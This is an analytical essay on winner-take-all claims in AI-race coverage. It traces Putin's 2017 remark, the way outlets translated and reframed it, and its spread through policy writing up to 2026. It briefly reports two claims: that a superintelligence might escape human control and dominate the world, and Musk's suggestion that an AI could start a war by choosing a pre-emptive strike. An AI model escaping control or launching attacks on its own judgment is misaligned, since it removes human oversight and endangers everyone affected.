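# Winner-take-all claims in coverage of the AI race since Putin's 2017 "ruler of the world" remark

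## The claim and the argument behind it

On 1 September 2017, Russian president Vladimir Putin told students in a talk about artificial intelligence (AI), "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the ..." as quoted in English in Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017). This is probably the best-known form of the winner-take-all claim that whoever leads in AI, or gets there first, gains lasting dominance while everyone else loses. The political scientist Michael Horowitz opened *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) with Putin's sentence, and credited him with bringing AI out of the laboratories and "to the forefront of international politics".

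Politicians still make much the same claim. On 13 September 2026, a reporter asked US President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins".

Putin and Trump both state a conclusion without an argument. Trump offered his as a reason for a policy when he was asked about safety, so the missing argument matters more than it would if he had only been adding colour to a speech. To judge whether the reason is a good one, we have to settle exactly what the argument should prove and then supply it.

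### Three claims that coverage runs together

Someone who calls AI a contest worth winning might mean any of these:

- Leading in AI brings advantages.
- The advantages last.
- The leader dominates everyone else.

The winner-take-all claim requires lasting dominance, but a country can lose a technological advantage quickly, or keep one for centuries without dominating others. Two older cases that the philosopher Nick Bostrom collected in *Superintelligence* (2014) illustrate this. The Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit about four months before the United States did, which gave it a brief advantage, at least in prestige. China kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years, on pain of death for anyone who revealed the technique. Romans paid high prices for cloth they never learnt to make, but China's advantage never made it the ruler of Rome.

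In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, made only the mildest of the three claims. He told reporters that if the United States lost its edge to China, "that would be a national security threat". This could be true even if the two stronger claims are false.

Trump's own formula is harder to place among the three claims. "Whoever wins AI wins" is close to a tautology, and a listener can read any of the three into it. On 22 September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins", again without specifying what the winner gets. Innocent (2026), in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*, reported the speech for the Nigerian newspaper The Sun under a headline that attributes the claim of world domination to Trump. None of the remarks quoted in the article go that far. The headline states the strongest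 of the three claims, which is a natural reading of Trump's phrase but not the only one.

### The terms

The *race frame* presents AI development in the news as a contest with runners, a finish line and one winner. Senator Ted Cruz used it when he announced a 2025 Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In a passage quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Sam Roggeveen, who writes on international security, finds the metaphor unsatisfactory in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, because it suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser, and even a decisive edge for the winner. The word "race" therefore already implies much of the winner-take-all claim. But a writer can use the frame out of habit, as a way of describing events, without making the claim itself, which is a prediction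 and can turn out to be false.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though some definitions are much more demanding. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define it as a system that is at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require the same proficiency in most cognitive tasks. They add that many people expect AGI within a decade, while a few maintain that it has already arrived. Because definitions differ, people who agree about what existing systems can do may still disagree about whether any of them is AGI.

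*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought. A chess program does not qualify, because it excels only at chess. Bostrom suggests that the gap between a superintelligence and a human may be more like the gap between an average person and a beetle or a worm than the gap between a genius and an average person. A system could become superintelligent by thinking better, by combining many smaller minds, or simply by thinking faster. In Bostrom's example, a mind running ten thousand times as fast as a human brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

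Since September 2026 the word has also had a much looser use. In the same speech to the United Nations, Trump announced that US government documents would replace "artificial" with "the much more accurate term 'super'" (The Express Tribune, *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). In that sense every AI system is super intelligence, and "whoever wins Superintelligence" may mean no more than "whoever wins AI", whereas the winner-take-all argument needs the older, narrower sense.

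*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. For Bostrom, it begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has access to modern information sources and tools, and ends when the machine vastly exceeds all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff, which Bostrom thought improbable, lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. How long a takeoff lasts is separate from when it starts, so someone could believe that human-level AI is a century away but that takeoff would then last only a week.

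Two measures of being ahead are easy to mix up. *Lead time* is how long the second developer needs to reach the level the first has now. The *capability gap* is how much more the leader's system can do than the follower's at the same moment. Suppose, crudely, that ability can be measured on a single scale and doubles every year. The leader's system is then about 1.4 times as able as that of a follower six months behind. If ability doubles every month instead, the same six-month lead makes the leader's system 64 times as able. So a reader told that one country is "six months ahead" also needs to know how fast the technology is improving to judge the capability gap.

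Lead time depends partly on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through an economy or to other countries after its invention. AI can spread cheaply through *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a follower copy part of the stronger model's ability without repeating all the work.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls what the winner is supposed to get a *decisive strategic advantage*, a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". The phrase has since become common in writing about advanced AI, although advocates of racing often use other words for much the same thing. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, cites "robust military superiority" in an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

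The definition sets a very high bar. Mateusz argues that being "merely much more powerful" is not enough, since the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to get the political outcomes it fought for. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might no longer be sufficient, and domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps even safety from any present or future attack. A state that could ruin its rivals but not prevent their retaliation would not meet that standard.

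Bostrom looked at six technologies that the Cold War superpowers regarded as strategically important, among them the atomic bomb, the satellite and the long-range missile. The nearest follower's lag ranged from roughly one month (putting a human into space) to 60 months (missiles carrying several warheads, each with its own target). Ordinary technological leads like these usually leave the rival free to copy the technology, bargain, and fight back if it must, whereas a decisive strategic advantage could let the leader take all of those options away.

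The atomic bomb is an awkward case on the list because the United States did not use its lead to dominate. The Soviet Union needed about 49 months to follow, and Bostrom thinks that in this interval, and for some time after it, the Americans may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The US government instead proposed in 1946, in what became known as the Baruch Plan, to put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan, and an arms race followed. Because a country can have the means to dominate without using them, Bostrom has a separate word, *singleton*, for a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could set up a singleton but would not necessarily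 do so.

In business, "winner-take-all" describes a market in which one firm ends up with nearly all the sales. Such a monopoly differs from a decisive strategic advantage because the firm must still obey a government's laws. Bostrom notes that a leading AI developer might be especially exposed to expropriation, taxation, or a forced break-up under anti-monopoly rules. A state, meanwhile, could in principle gain a decisive strategic advantage from a system it never sold to anyone. Evidence that one firm will capture the AI market is therefore not by itself evidence that one country will rule the others, or vice versa.

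### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the argument that Putin's sentence lacks looks something like this:

1. AI development is a race with a finish line, usually AGI or superintelligence.
2. A small lead in that race grows into a large capability gap.
3. Rivals cannot catch up before the leader has made its advantage permanent.
4. The capability gap becomes power over other states, including those with nuclear weapons.
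5. The winner controls what it has built.

Therefore whoever gets there first gains lasting dominance, and everyone else loses.

The winner-take-all claim requires all five premises. The milder claim, that leading in AI brings advantages, would be true without any of them, even if AI were merely a very useful tool.

A competition without a finish line can have leaders but no winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that countries compete over economic output, yet "there is no GDP race", because no level of GDP ends the contest. In their view, a decisive strategic advantage would count as a finish line, and it is unclear what else could. The opening premise therefore assumes more than it seems to. If the finish line is AGI, the argument has to show that reaching it would settle the contest. If it is a decisive strategic advantage, whether there is a race at all depends on the other premises,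 because they are the reasons for thinking such an advantage is possible.

If a small lead stays small, the leader is permanently a few months ahead, which may earn it a great deal of money without giving it global dominance. If the lead grows but rivals eventually catch up, the leader has a temporary monopoly, like the American monopoly on nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

The premise about power must link a lead in AI capability to power over other governments. A country with by far the most capable AI in the world might still face an opponent with a *second strike*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy attacks first. For the premise to hold, the capability gap must remove this threat or make it irrelevant.

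Control comes last in the list, but a country can't be called the winner without it. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself end up at the top of the international order, where it would dominate everyone, including the country that built it.

Whether a country *should* race is a separate question from the five premises and depends on further assumptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Their second assumption combines several of the steps above: AGI automates most labour, the automation speeds up economic and technological growth, and superiority in those areas leads to military superiority.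 Mateusz likewise distinguishes between the theses that an AI conferring a decisive strategic advantage is possible in principle, that the United States could build one soon enough to justify the investment, that American possession of it would be good for the United States, and that racing is the best bet even after rivals react. In Mateusz's account, people usually argue about the last thesis and leave the others in the background.

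News stories can leave even more unstated. Suppose a story with the invented headline "China Edges Past US in AI Race to Rule the World" reports that a Chinese company's model scored two points higher than the best American one on a programming test, and every fact in the story is correct. The reporter can mention a race without ever explaining where it ends. The story gives no reason to think the lead will grow from two points to two hundred, and no estimate of how many weeks the American company needs to match the score. Nor does it explain how a lead on a programming test would become authority over states with nuclear missiles. Because the headline refers to "China", readers will easily assume that the Chinese state commands the company and that the company commands whatever it builds next.

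## What Putin said in 2017 and what was reported

Putin made the remark at a careers event for schoolchildren in the Yaroslavl region, northeast of Moscow, on 1 September 2017, the Day of Knowledge, which opens the Russian school year. The event was a nationwide "open lesson" on the theme "Russia Focused on the Future". According to *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'* (2017), a report by the Russian state-funded broadcaster RT, the lesson lasted 45 minutes, students and teachers from 16,000 schools took part, and the total audience exceeded a million. Putin talked about space, medicine and the human brain as well as AI, and the students watched videos about projects such as nuclear icebreakers and a new space launch centre.

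The official English transcript, the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), covers only Putin's opening remarks, which do not mention AI. Much of what he said concerned competition between countries, which he called "strong and even fierce". He told the students that some countries had far more people than Russia and some had much more effective technology, so Russia would need "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He added that he meant competitors, not enemies. He then advised the students to choose a specialism early, perhaps in space exploration, energy, transport, biology or cognitive science.

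Putin made the remark about ruling the world to teenagers who were deciding what to study, just after telling them that other countries were ahead in technology. He may have meant every word, but in that setting the remark sounds more like encouragement to enter an important field than the announcement of a strategy.

### Three English versions

News organisations translated and summarised the AI passage in different ways for English-speaking readers. Besides RT's, the main versions were the Associated Press's *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) and a CNN story that the local American news site GantNews republished.

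| | RT | Associated Press | CNN, on GantNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will rule, in the reporter's summary | whoever "masters it first" | whoever "reaches a breakthrough" | "the country that takes the lead" |
| Who will rule, in Putin's quoted words | "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere" | "the one who becomes the leader in this sphere" | same as RT |
| Monopoly | Putin would not like anyone to "monopolize" AI | a monopoly would be "strongly undesirable" | better to keep a monopoly out of any one "pair of hands" |
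| Sharing | Russia would share its know-how with the world, as it does nuclear technology | Russia would share its know-how with other nations | Russia would share its technology, as it does "atomic and nuclear technology" |
| Drones | no mention | the side that loses its drones must surrender | no mention |

The three versions agree on Putin's sentence, in which a "leader" becomes "ruler of the world", but the reporters' opening summaries differ. The words "first", "breakthrough" and "country" do not appear in the quoted sentence.

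Each of these small changes in wording adds a piece of the winner-take-all argument that Putin left out. A leader can later be overtaken, but nobody can be first to a breakthrough that someone else has already reached. The Associated Press summary therefore gives the contest an end point, which is the opening premise of the argument, and RT's "first" does much the same. CNN's "country" limits the contestants to countries, whereas "whoever" could also include a company. Three days after the lesson, Android Authority's headline, *Putin: The nation that rules AI, rules the world* (2017), changed "whoever" to a nation and leading in AI to ruling it.

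Some outlets went much further. In Fortune on 4 September, Meyer complained that "more excitable" ones had reported Putin as saying that Russia would use AI to take over the world, and quoted the lines about monopoly and sharing to correct them. Meyer also compared Putin's worry about monopoly to a fear he attributed to Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, that AI might pass so quickly into superintelligence that competing projects would be "left in the dust". Putin does not mention superintelligence or the speed of progress in any of the three versions. The comparison is reasonable, since a fast takeoff is one way a monopoly could arise, but the theory is Bostrom's, and a reader could easily think that Putin had endorsed it.

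A post on the LSE blogs notes that the press widely took Putin to be dividing nations, in particular the United States and China. It suggests a gentler reading, that he may have been talking about new business and social leaders who could use AI to change industry and society. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the lesson. Putin had opened with competition between countries and Russian sovereignty, and his promise to share the technology was about what Russia would do. CNN added the word "country" to the quoted sentence, but the addition is probably faithful to what he meant.

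### What the short quotation leaves out

In all three versions, Putin also said that AI brought great opportunities along with threats that were hard to foresee, that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly, and that Russia would share what it learnt if it became the leader.

The line about monopoly changes what Putin appeared to want, but it does not weaken his prediction. If anything, it depends on that prediction, because a monopoly in AI is only worth fearing on this scale if its holder could rule the world. Someone who quotes the "ruler of the world" sentence alone therefore reports Putin's forecast correctly but misrepresents his attitude. The omission matters much more when the quotation is used to show that Russia intends to dominate the world through AI than when it is used to show that a head of state believed domination was possible.

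Putin's offer to share know-how is a more serious problem for the winner-take-all reading, because he was in effect describing a leader that could rule but chooses not to. If a leader shares its know-how with everyone else, it stops being far ahead and the rest of the world does not lose.

The offer to share AI applied only if Russia won, and Putin had just described Russia as a country with stronger competitors. The comparison with nuclear technology also limits the offer. Russia builds nuclear power stations for other countries and sells them fuel, but it does not share its warhead designs, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. If Russia shared AI on the same terms, other countries might receive useful commercial systems while Moscow kept the military ones, which would matter most for ruling other countries.

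Only the Associated Press version includes Putin's prediction that drones would fight future wars, and that when one side's drones had destroyed the other's, the loser would have "no other choice but to surrender". This is the closest he came to explaining how technological superiority turns into power over another state, but few people quote it.

This explanation is incomplete, because a country that has lost its drones must surrender only if it has no other weapon it is willing to use. Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads in 2017, and it is hard to imagine Putin accepting that a Russia without drones would have to give up. It is also unclear how closely he connected drones with AI. EWDN's *Putin to Russian students* cites Gregory Allen, then a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, who noted that people still operated Russia's military robots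 and drones remotely. In April 2017, the Defence Ministry had announced a plan to supply the army with AI-powered robotic units by 2025. CNN's story also mentioned a project, reported by Russian state media, to develop cruise missiles that would analyse radar signals and choose their own height, speed and direction. The Russian military was therefore planning to use AI in weapons, but the kind of war Putin described could in principle be fought with drones under human control.

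### Musk's reply

Musk responded on Twitter on 4 September 2017, the same day as Meyer's article. He named China and Russia, expected every country with strong computer science to follow, and wrote that he thought national competition for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. In a second post he added that an AI system, rather than any country's leaders, might start the war if it judged that a pre-emptive strike was the best way to win.

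According to EWDN, Musk had been one of 117 technology leaders who called on the United Nations in August to ban lethal autonomous weapons. They warned of a "third revolution in warfare" and of battles too fast for people to follow.

Putin and Musk made different predictions, though news coverage can easily present them as agreeing that AI decides who rules. Putin predicted a winner, while Musk warned in his first post that the contest itself could cause a war. Such a war could start while the two sides were level, or because each wrongly believed that the other was about to pull ahead. Musk's prediction could come true even if Putin's is false, as long as governments believe Putin's, because a government that expects its rival to rule the world next year has a reason to attack this year. In his second post, Musk also rejected the premise that the winner controls what it has built. None of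 this is evidence that such a war is likely. Musk offered an opinion in two short posts and gave no argument for ranking AI above other possible causes of a world war.

### The sequel in November 2026

In May 2019 Putin returned to the subject, telling a meeting on AI policy that anyone who secured a monopoly in AI would become the ruler of the world. This combined the two halves of his 2017 remark. At a Moscow conference in November 2023, he used the monopoly argument against the West, as GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* reported, and promised a much more ambitious Russian strategy. By then other people were repeating the original sentence, and *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) featured it on the technology site TechRadar as late as July 2026.

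In November 2026 Putin made two statements about AI leadership within eight days. He made the first on 19 November in Shenzhen, China, at a press conference after a three-way meeting with Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Putin said that Russia had a global advantage in AI. RT's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reported the claim in one sentence and did not explain what the advantage was or over whom Russia held it. The newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, in *Путин отметил глобальное преимущество РФ в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026), added that the three leaders had discussed the threats from AI. In these reports, Putin did not say that the advantage would last or that it gave Russia power over anyone.

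The second statement came on 26 November in Moscow, at AI Journey, an annual conference held by the Russian bank Sberbank. Putin attends every year, and the president of Kazakhstan, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, also took part this time, according to Kommersant's *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026). The fullest account of Putin's remarks on leadership in AI is in Spanish, in RT's *Putin revela las claves para liderar el desarrollo de la IA* (2026). Putin said that the situation in technology had changed radically, and that having even the latest AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority or long-term sustainable development. To lead, he said, a country also had to get people and autonomous systems to work together as smoothly as possible, which meant reorganising management, production, the economy and social life.

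Two Russian outlets drew opposite headlines from this appearance. The business news outlet RBC, in *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026), announced that Putin had revised his words about the "ruler of the world". Infox.ru, in *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026), announced that the country leading in AI would become ruler of the world, and cited Putin as the authority. Both used the word *vlastelin*, which is grander than the English "ruler" and closer to "lord" or "master". (Russian readers know it from the title of *The Lord of the Rings*.)

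The two reports conflict less than their headlines do. Infox paraphrased Putin as warning that leading countries would become rulers of the world, but the only words it quoted in support were "I spoke about this 10 years ago". He could have said that to repeat the old claim, or to introduce it before explaining what had changed. RT's account fits the second possibility better, because "no longer guarantees" suggests Putin thought that having the best AI once did guarantee superiority. Haberler's *Putin, Moskova'da AI sahipliğinin dünyaya hükmetmeyi garantilemediğini söyledi* (2026), a Turkish report from the following day, says Putin stated that owning AI does not guarantee ruling the world, which also connects the new point to the old remark.

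Putin therefore most likely recalled his famous sentence and then qualified it. This is an inference from short reports, and neither RT nor Infox gave the passage in full. If he repeated the warning after the qualification without retracting it, Infox's headline would be fairer than it looks.

RBC summarised the earlier claim as one about a monopoly in AI. But in 2017 Putin said that the *leader* would rule, and he mentioned monopoly separately, as something to avoid. RBC's summary matches his 2019 version much better. The difference affects what there was to revise. "Whoever has a monopoly will rule" is a weaker claim than "whoever leads will rule", because a country can lead without a monopoly.

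In RT's account, Putin changed his mind about how a country becomes the leader in AI but said nothing about what the leader gets. Someone could consistently hold his 2017 view that the leader in AI will rule the world and also believe that a country becomes the leader by using AI across its economy rather than by owning the newest model. But the new statement does contradict the Associated Press's 2017 summary, in which whoever reaches a "breakthrough" comes to dominate, because it says that even the latest AI does not secure superiority.

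The rest of the speech was largely about spreading the use of AI within Russia. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reported that Putin aimed to extend AI to every area of the economy and of people's lives, and RT's *De peligros a beneficios* (2026) reported his view that practically everyone will have to learn to handle it. Шилова's *Путин выступил на конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта». Главное* (2026) reported that he proposed updating the national AI strategy to run until 2036 and set out priorities for introducing Russian-made models. These plans fit the claim that adoption decides who leads. But a government that doubted its own companies would build the most capable models might also be expected to emphasise adoption, so the change of emphasis is weak evidence about how AI competition works.

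Another headline from that day sharpened a remark with a small change in wording. The state news agency RIA Novosti titled its story *ИИ может стать еще более мощным оружием в руках человека, заявил Путин* (2026), or "AI could become an even more powerful weapon in human hands, Putin said." In the agency's own summary of the story, AI could become an even more powerful *tool*, for creation as well as for harm, including in war. The Russian words for "weapon" and "tool", *oruzhie* and *orudie*, differ by one letter in Cyrillic.

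Infox also reported Putin as saying that Russia must avoid a situation in which somebody abroad could press a button and everything would stop working, and that nobody must ever be able to use AI against Russia. This suggests a second way, after the drones he mentioned in 2017, that a lead in AI could become power over another country. The follower comes to depend on the leader's systems, which the leader can then switch off. This is more modest than conquest and in some ways more plausible, since it requires neither superintelligence nor a war. But it works only against countries that have let themselves become dependent, and a country can protect itself by running its own models, even if they are worse than the leader's.

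## How the quotation spread through news coverage and policy writing

Within days of Putin's lesson, reporters were using his sentence to open stories about other countries. TechNewsWorld (2017) quoted it at the top of an article on military AI, then turned to the United States and China, which it said both regarded AI as a key to winning future wars. Engadget's *Putin says the country that perfects AI* (2017) also changed the condition in its headline, making the ruler of the world the country that "perfects" AI. Like the Associated Press's "breakthrough", the word gives the contest an end point.

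Engadget reported Putin's promise to share Russian know-how but advised readers to be skeptical of it. Many readers probably never heard about the promise. Axios' *Russia, AI, and the future of war* said his more reassuring remarks were "lost in the din".

WIRED's contribution that September was an article by Tom Simonite headlined "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race". As a headline this is milder than it sounds. It mentions several superpowers and no winner, and an arms race can run for decades, as the American and Soviet one did, without either side ruling the other. Researchers at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, later quoted it as an example of arms-race headlines. (Their footnote dates it to August 2017, before Putin spoke, which is a mistake.)

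On 5 September the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published Gregory Allen's commentary *Putin and Musk are right: Whoever masters AI will run the world*, which CNN also carried. Allen (2017) agreed with the two men about much less than its title suggests. He expected AI to change military technology as much as aircraft and nuclear weapons had. He also agreed with Musk that countries were pursuing superiority in AI and that this brought new risks. But he did not expect AI breakthroughs to make Russia ruler of the world, because the American and Chinese digital industries were larger, more sophisticated and growing faster.

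Allen worried that Russia could lead in *using* AI as a weapon. He pointed out that Russia had never been a leader in internet technology, yet it had built a force of hackers able to cut off part of Ukraine's electricity. A Russian government committee had also approved a plan for remote-controlled and AI-controlled machines to supply 30% of the country's combat power by 2030.

If Allen is right, the title is at best half true. In his hacking example, a country gained power from a technology that others had mastered better. Allen may not have chosen the title, since editors often write headlines, but anyone who saw only the title would think he supported Putin's claim.

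### What Horowitz argued after quoting Putin

Horowitz quoted Putin's words from a story in The Verge in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (May 2018). He treated them as a sign of a growing belief that AI would be critical to work, society and military power, and tested that belief against research on how armed forces adopt new technology. He considered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as AlphaGo, which plays Go.

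He first asked what kind of technology AI is. He compared it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which he called enabling technologies because they go into many other products, including weapons. A missile has one purpose, and a country either has it or doesn't, but it is much harder to say what would have counted as winning a race for electricity.

Horowitz's second point was that inventing a technology is different from using it well. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but treated it mainly as a base for planes that spotted targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies worked out that a carrier could be a floating airfield with its own striking power. Every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move and direct troops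 quickly.

The third step concerned diffusion. Horowitz's own "adoption capacity theory" holds that a military innovation spreads faster when it costs less and when armed forces need to reorganise less to use it. The faster it spreads, the less its first owner gains. He applied this to two scenarios:

- If military AI grows out of commercial AI, companies in many countries will copy each other and the leader will struggle to stay ahead. Horowitz thought the closest precedent was the late-nineteenth-century competition in steel and chemicals, which involved many countries, rather than the two-sided space race.
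- If the most important military systems have no civilian counterpart, rivals will find them harder to copy and the first mover will gain more. His main example was software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed.

Even in the second scenario, Horowitz expected the competition to continue among the existing great powers. He also thought the strongest military might be most at risk, because leaders often fail to see that they need to reorganise.

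Horowitz discussed how AGI might affect the competition between countries in only one paragraph. He granted that AGI could be an "end point" to the competition if the first country to develop it could lock in economic or military leadership before others caught up. He thought this unlikely, because AGI probably wouldn't arrive as a single event and no country's lead would be large enough. He had already put AGI outside the article's scope, and he did not defend his prediction at length.

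So his article is a good reply to Putin's sentence if "artificial intelligence" means the AI of 2018, but a much weaker one if it means superintelligence. He also wrote that comparing AI to the space race, even if inexact, could be useful to the United States if it made the stakes clearer and prompted the government to act.

Horowitz's opening stayed in circulation longer than the argument that followed it. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry* introduces the quotation with "famously claimed" and reports a growing belief that AI will have a "huge and potentially deterministic influence" on global politics. Horowitz had used almost the same phrase, with "large" for "huge", to sum up what the statements of Putin, Musk and others seemed to imply. The resemblance suggests that writers were passing on the whole opening paragraph, not only the quotation.

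### China takes Russia's place

Almost nobody who quoted Putin expected Russia to win. GZERO Media remarked in 2018 that Putin probably knew he would not be the leader, and described the contest as "the United States vs China". Dougherty and Jay (2018) opened *Russia Tries to Get Smart about Artificial Intelligence* with the scene in Yaroslavl, then called the United States and China the "undisputed world leaders". They put Russia's entire market for AI and machine learning at under $12 million in 2017. The Pentagon budgeted about $7.4 billion that year for AI, big data and cloud computing, roughly 600 times as much. Although a national market and a military budget are different kinds of quantity, the gap is so large that the distinction hardly matters.

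Dougherty and Jay also recorded a small example of the switch. In January 2018, at a BBC event in London, someone asked Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, about Putin's prediction. Schmidt brought up China himself, replying that he was very concerned and that "both the Russian and the Chinese leaders" had recognised the commercial and military value of AI.

Three years later, Schmidt was chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a 15-member body that advised Congress and the White House. Its members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. The Commission approved its 750-page final report on 1 March 2021. According to the report, China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), from January, said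 that only the United States and China had the resources, companies, talent and "innovation ecosystem" to lead the world in AI. The draft describes Russia as a dangerous country that automates weapons, spreads disinformation and tests autonomous systems in Syria, but not as a contender for first place.

The headline of Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) strengthened the commission's warning, turning the possibility that China would take the lead into a prediction that it would dominate. The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* quoted Putin's remark in its story about the report, using a Russian president's words to describe the stakes of a contest with China. But the report may have mattered more inside government than in the press. The Nation's critical *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up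 a Military Tech Race* noted that the national media paid it "scant attention" while senior officials read it closely and with admiration.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman paired Putin's remark with China's ambitions in a single sentence of *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in The Washington Post in July 2024. He wrote that Putin had "darkly warned" about who would rule the world, and that China aimed to become the global leader in AI by 2030. A reader can easily combine the two claims and conclude that China means to rule the world.

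These writers reasonably worried more about China than about Russia, since China was much better placed to lead. But Putin's sentence is evidence of what Putin believed, or at least of what he wanted Russian teenagers to believe, not of what Chinese leaders believe. China's target is evidence that China wants to lead, but not that its leaders expect to rule the world through AI, and Altman's sentence contains no other evidence of that. Horowitz came a little closer when he quoted China's 2017 strategy, which proposed to "build China's first mover advantage". A first-mover advantage can be small or temporary, however, and a government might want one in AI for the same reasons it would want one in electric cars.

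By 2026 American officials could make Putin's point without quoting him. Drexel (2026) writes in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that warnings about losing the AI race to China are routine in Washington, and that American leaders agree the race will shape the balance of power between the two countries.

### A broad technology becomes a single prize

The Commission's report challenged the idea that AI is one thing to be won. NSCAI's *Final Report* said that AI is "not a single technology breakthrough" like a stealth bomber, and that the race for AI supremacy is not like the race to the moon. The January draft compared AI to electricity, which Thomas Edison called the "field of fields". It also warned that putting AI to use is "a slog even after the science is settled", and that AI tools were already spreading quickly around the world.

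The Commission still used the language of victory. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the report, urged the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". It predicted that the country with the most productive and resilient economy would be best placed for "world leadership". This claim is milder than Putin's because it ties leadership to a strong economy, to which AI is one contributor. NSCAI's chairs also called for help from old allies and new partners in their letter at the front of the report, which is hard to reconcile with a contest that everyone but the leader loses.

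Altman's version of the quotation went further towards a winner-take-all claim. In RT's English text, the future ruler is whoever becomes "the leader in this sphere". Altman wrote that Putin had warned that "the country that wins the AI race" would "become the ruler of the world". He put only the last six words in quotation marks, so he did not misquote Putin, but the words about winning a race were his own. They attributed to Putin the premise that the race ends with a winner, which Putin had not stated.

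The paraphrase then spread. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) reported in Fortune that Putin had said "the winner of the AI race" would become the ruler of the world. Meyer had complained in the same magazine in 2017 that outlets were exaggerating the remark.

Altman wrote that the world had to choose between AI led by democracies and AI led by authoritarian governments, with "no third option". Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) previewed his article with a headline that named China as the opponent. Yet the harms he described were much smaller than world rule. According to Ma, Altman warned that authoritarian governments in the lead could hold on to power at home, make companies hand over users' data, and develop new cyberweapons. To prevent this, he proposed four measures that a reader could support without believing that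 anyone will rule the world: better security for AI technology, far more data centres and power plants (which his own company would need), rules on exports and foreign investment, and international norms for AI.

In 2025, the prize got a more specific name, artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is a collection from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute. Horowitz was its associate director when he set AGI aside in 2018. The collection discusses whether the greatest danger lies in the unclear period before AGI or in the race itself, and whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive tools more widely available.

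This change is substantive, because AI had improved enormously since 2018 and a question that Horowitz could leave to others then had become urgent. It also makes the idea of a finish line easier to defend, since someone can be first to build AGI but not first to build "AI". But the word "race" in the title doesn't settle whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, and the paper leaves the effect on the nuclear balance open.

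Afifi-Sabet's July 2026 "quote of the day" article in TechRadar combined both changes. It opens with the United States and China and describes AI as a tool a superpower could use to "dominate the world stage". It quotes Putin's comment about opportunities and threats but omits his remarks about monopoly and sharing. Afifi-Sabet then concedes that AI has not reached the point where one country can dominate, but does not explain why the prediction should come true later.

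Afifi-Sabet also wrote that "the US" had begun restricting powerful models such as Mythos. Anthropic itself had limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published that June by the research group Epoch AI. If Afifi-Sabet's article refers to this restriction, it attributes a company's decision to the country and makes it look as though the American government already controls what American companies build.

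### How common the race frame is

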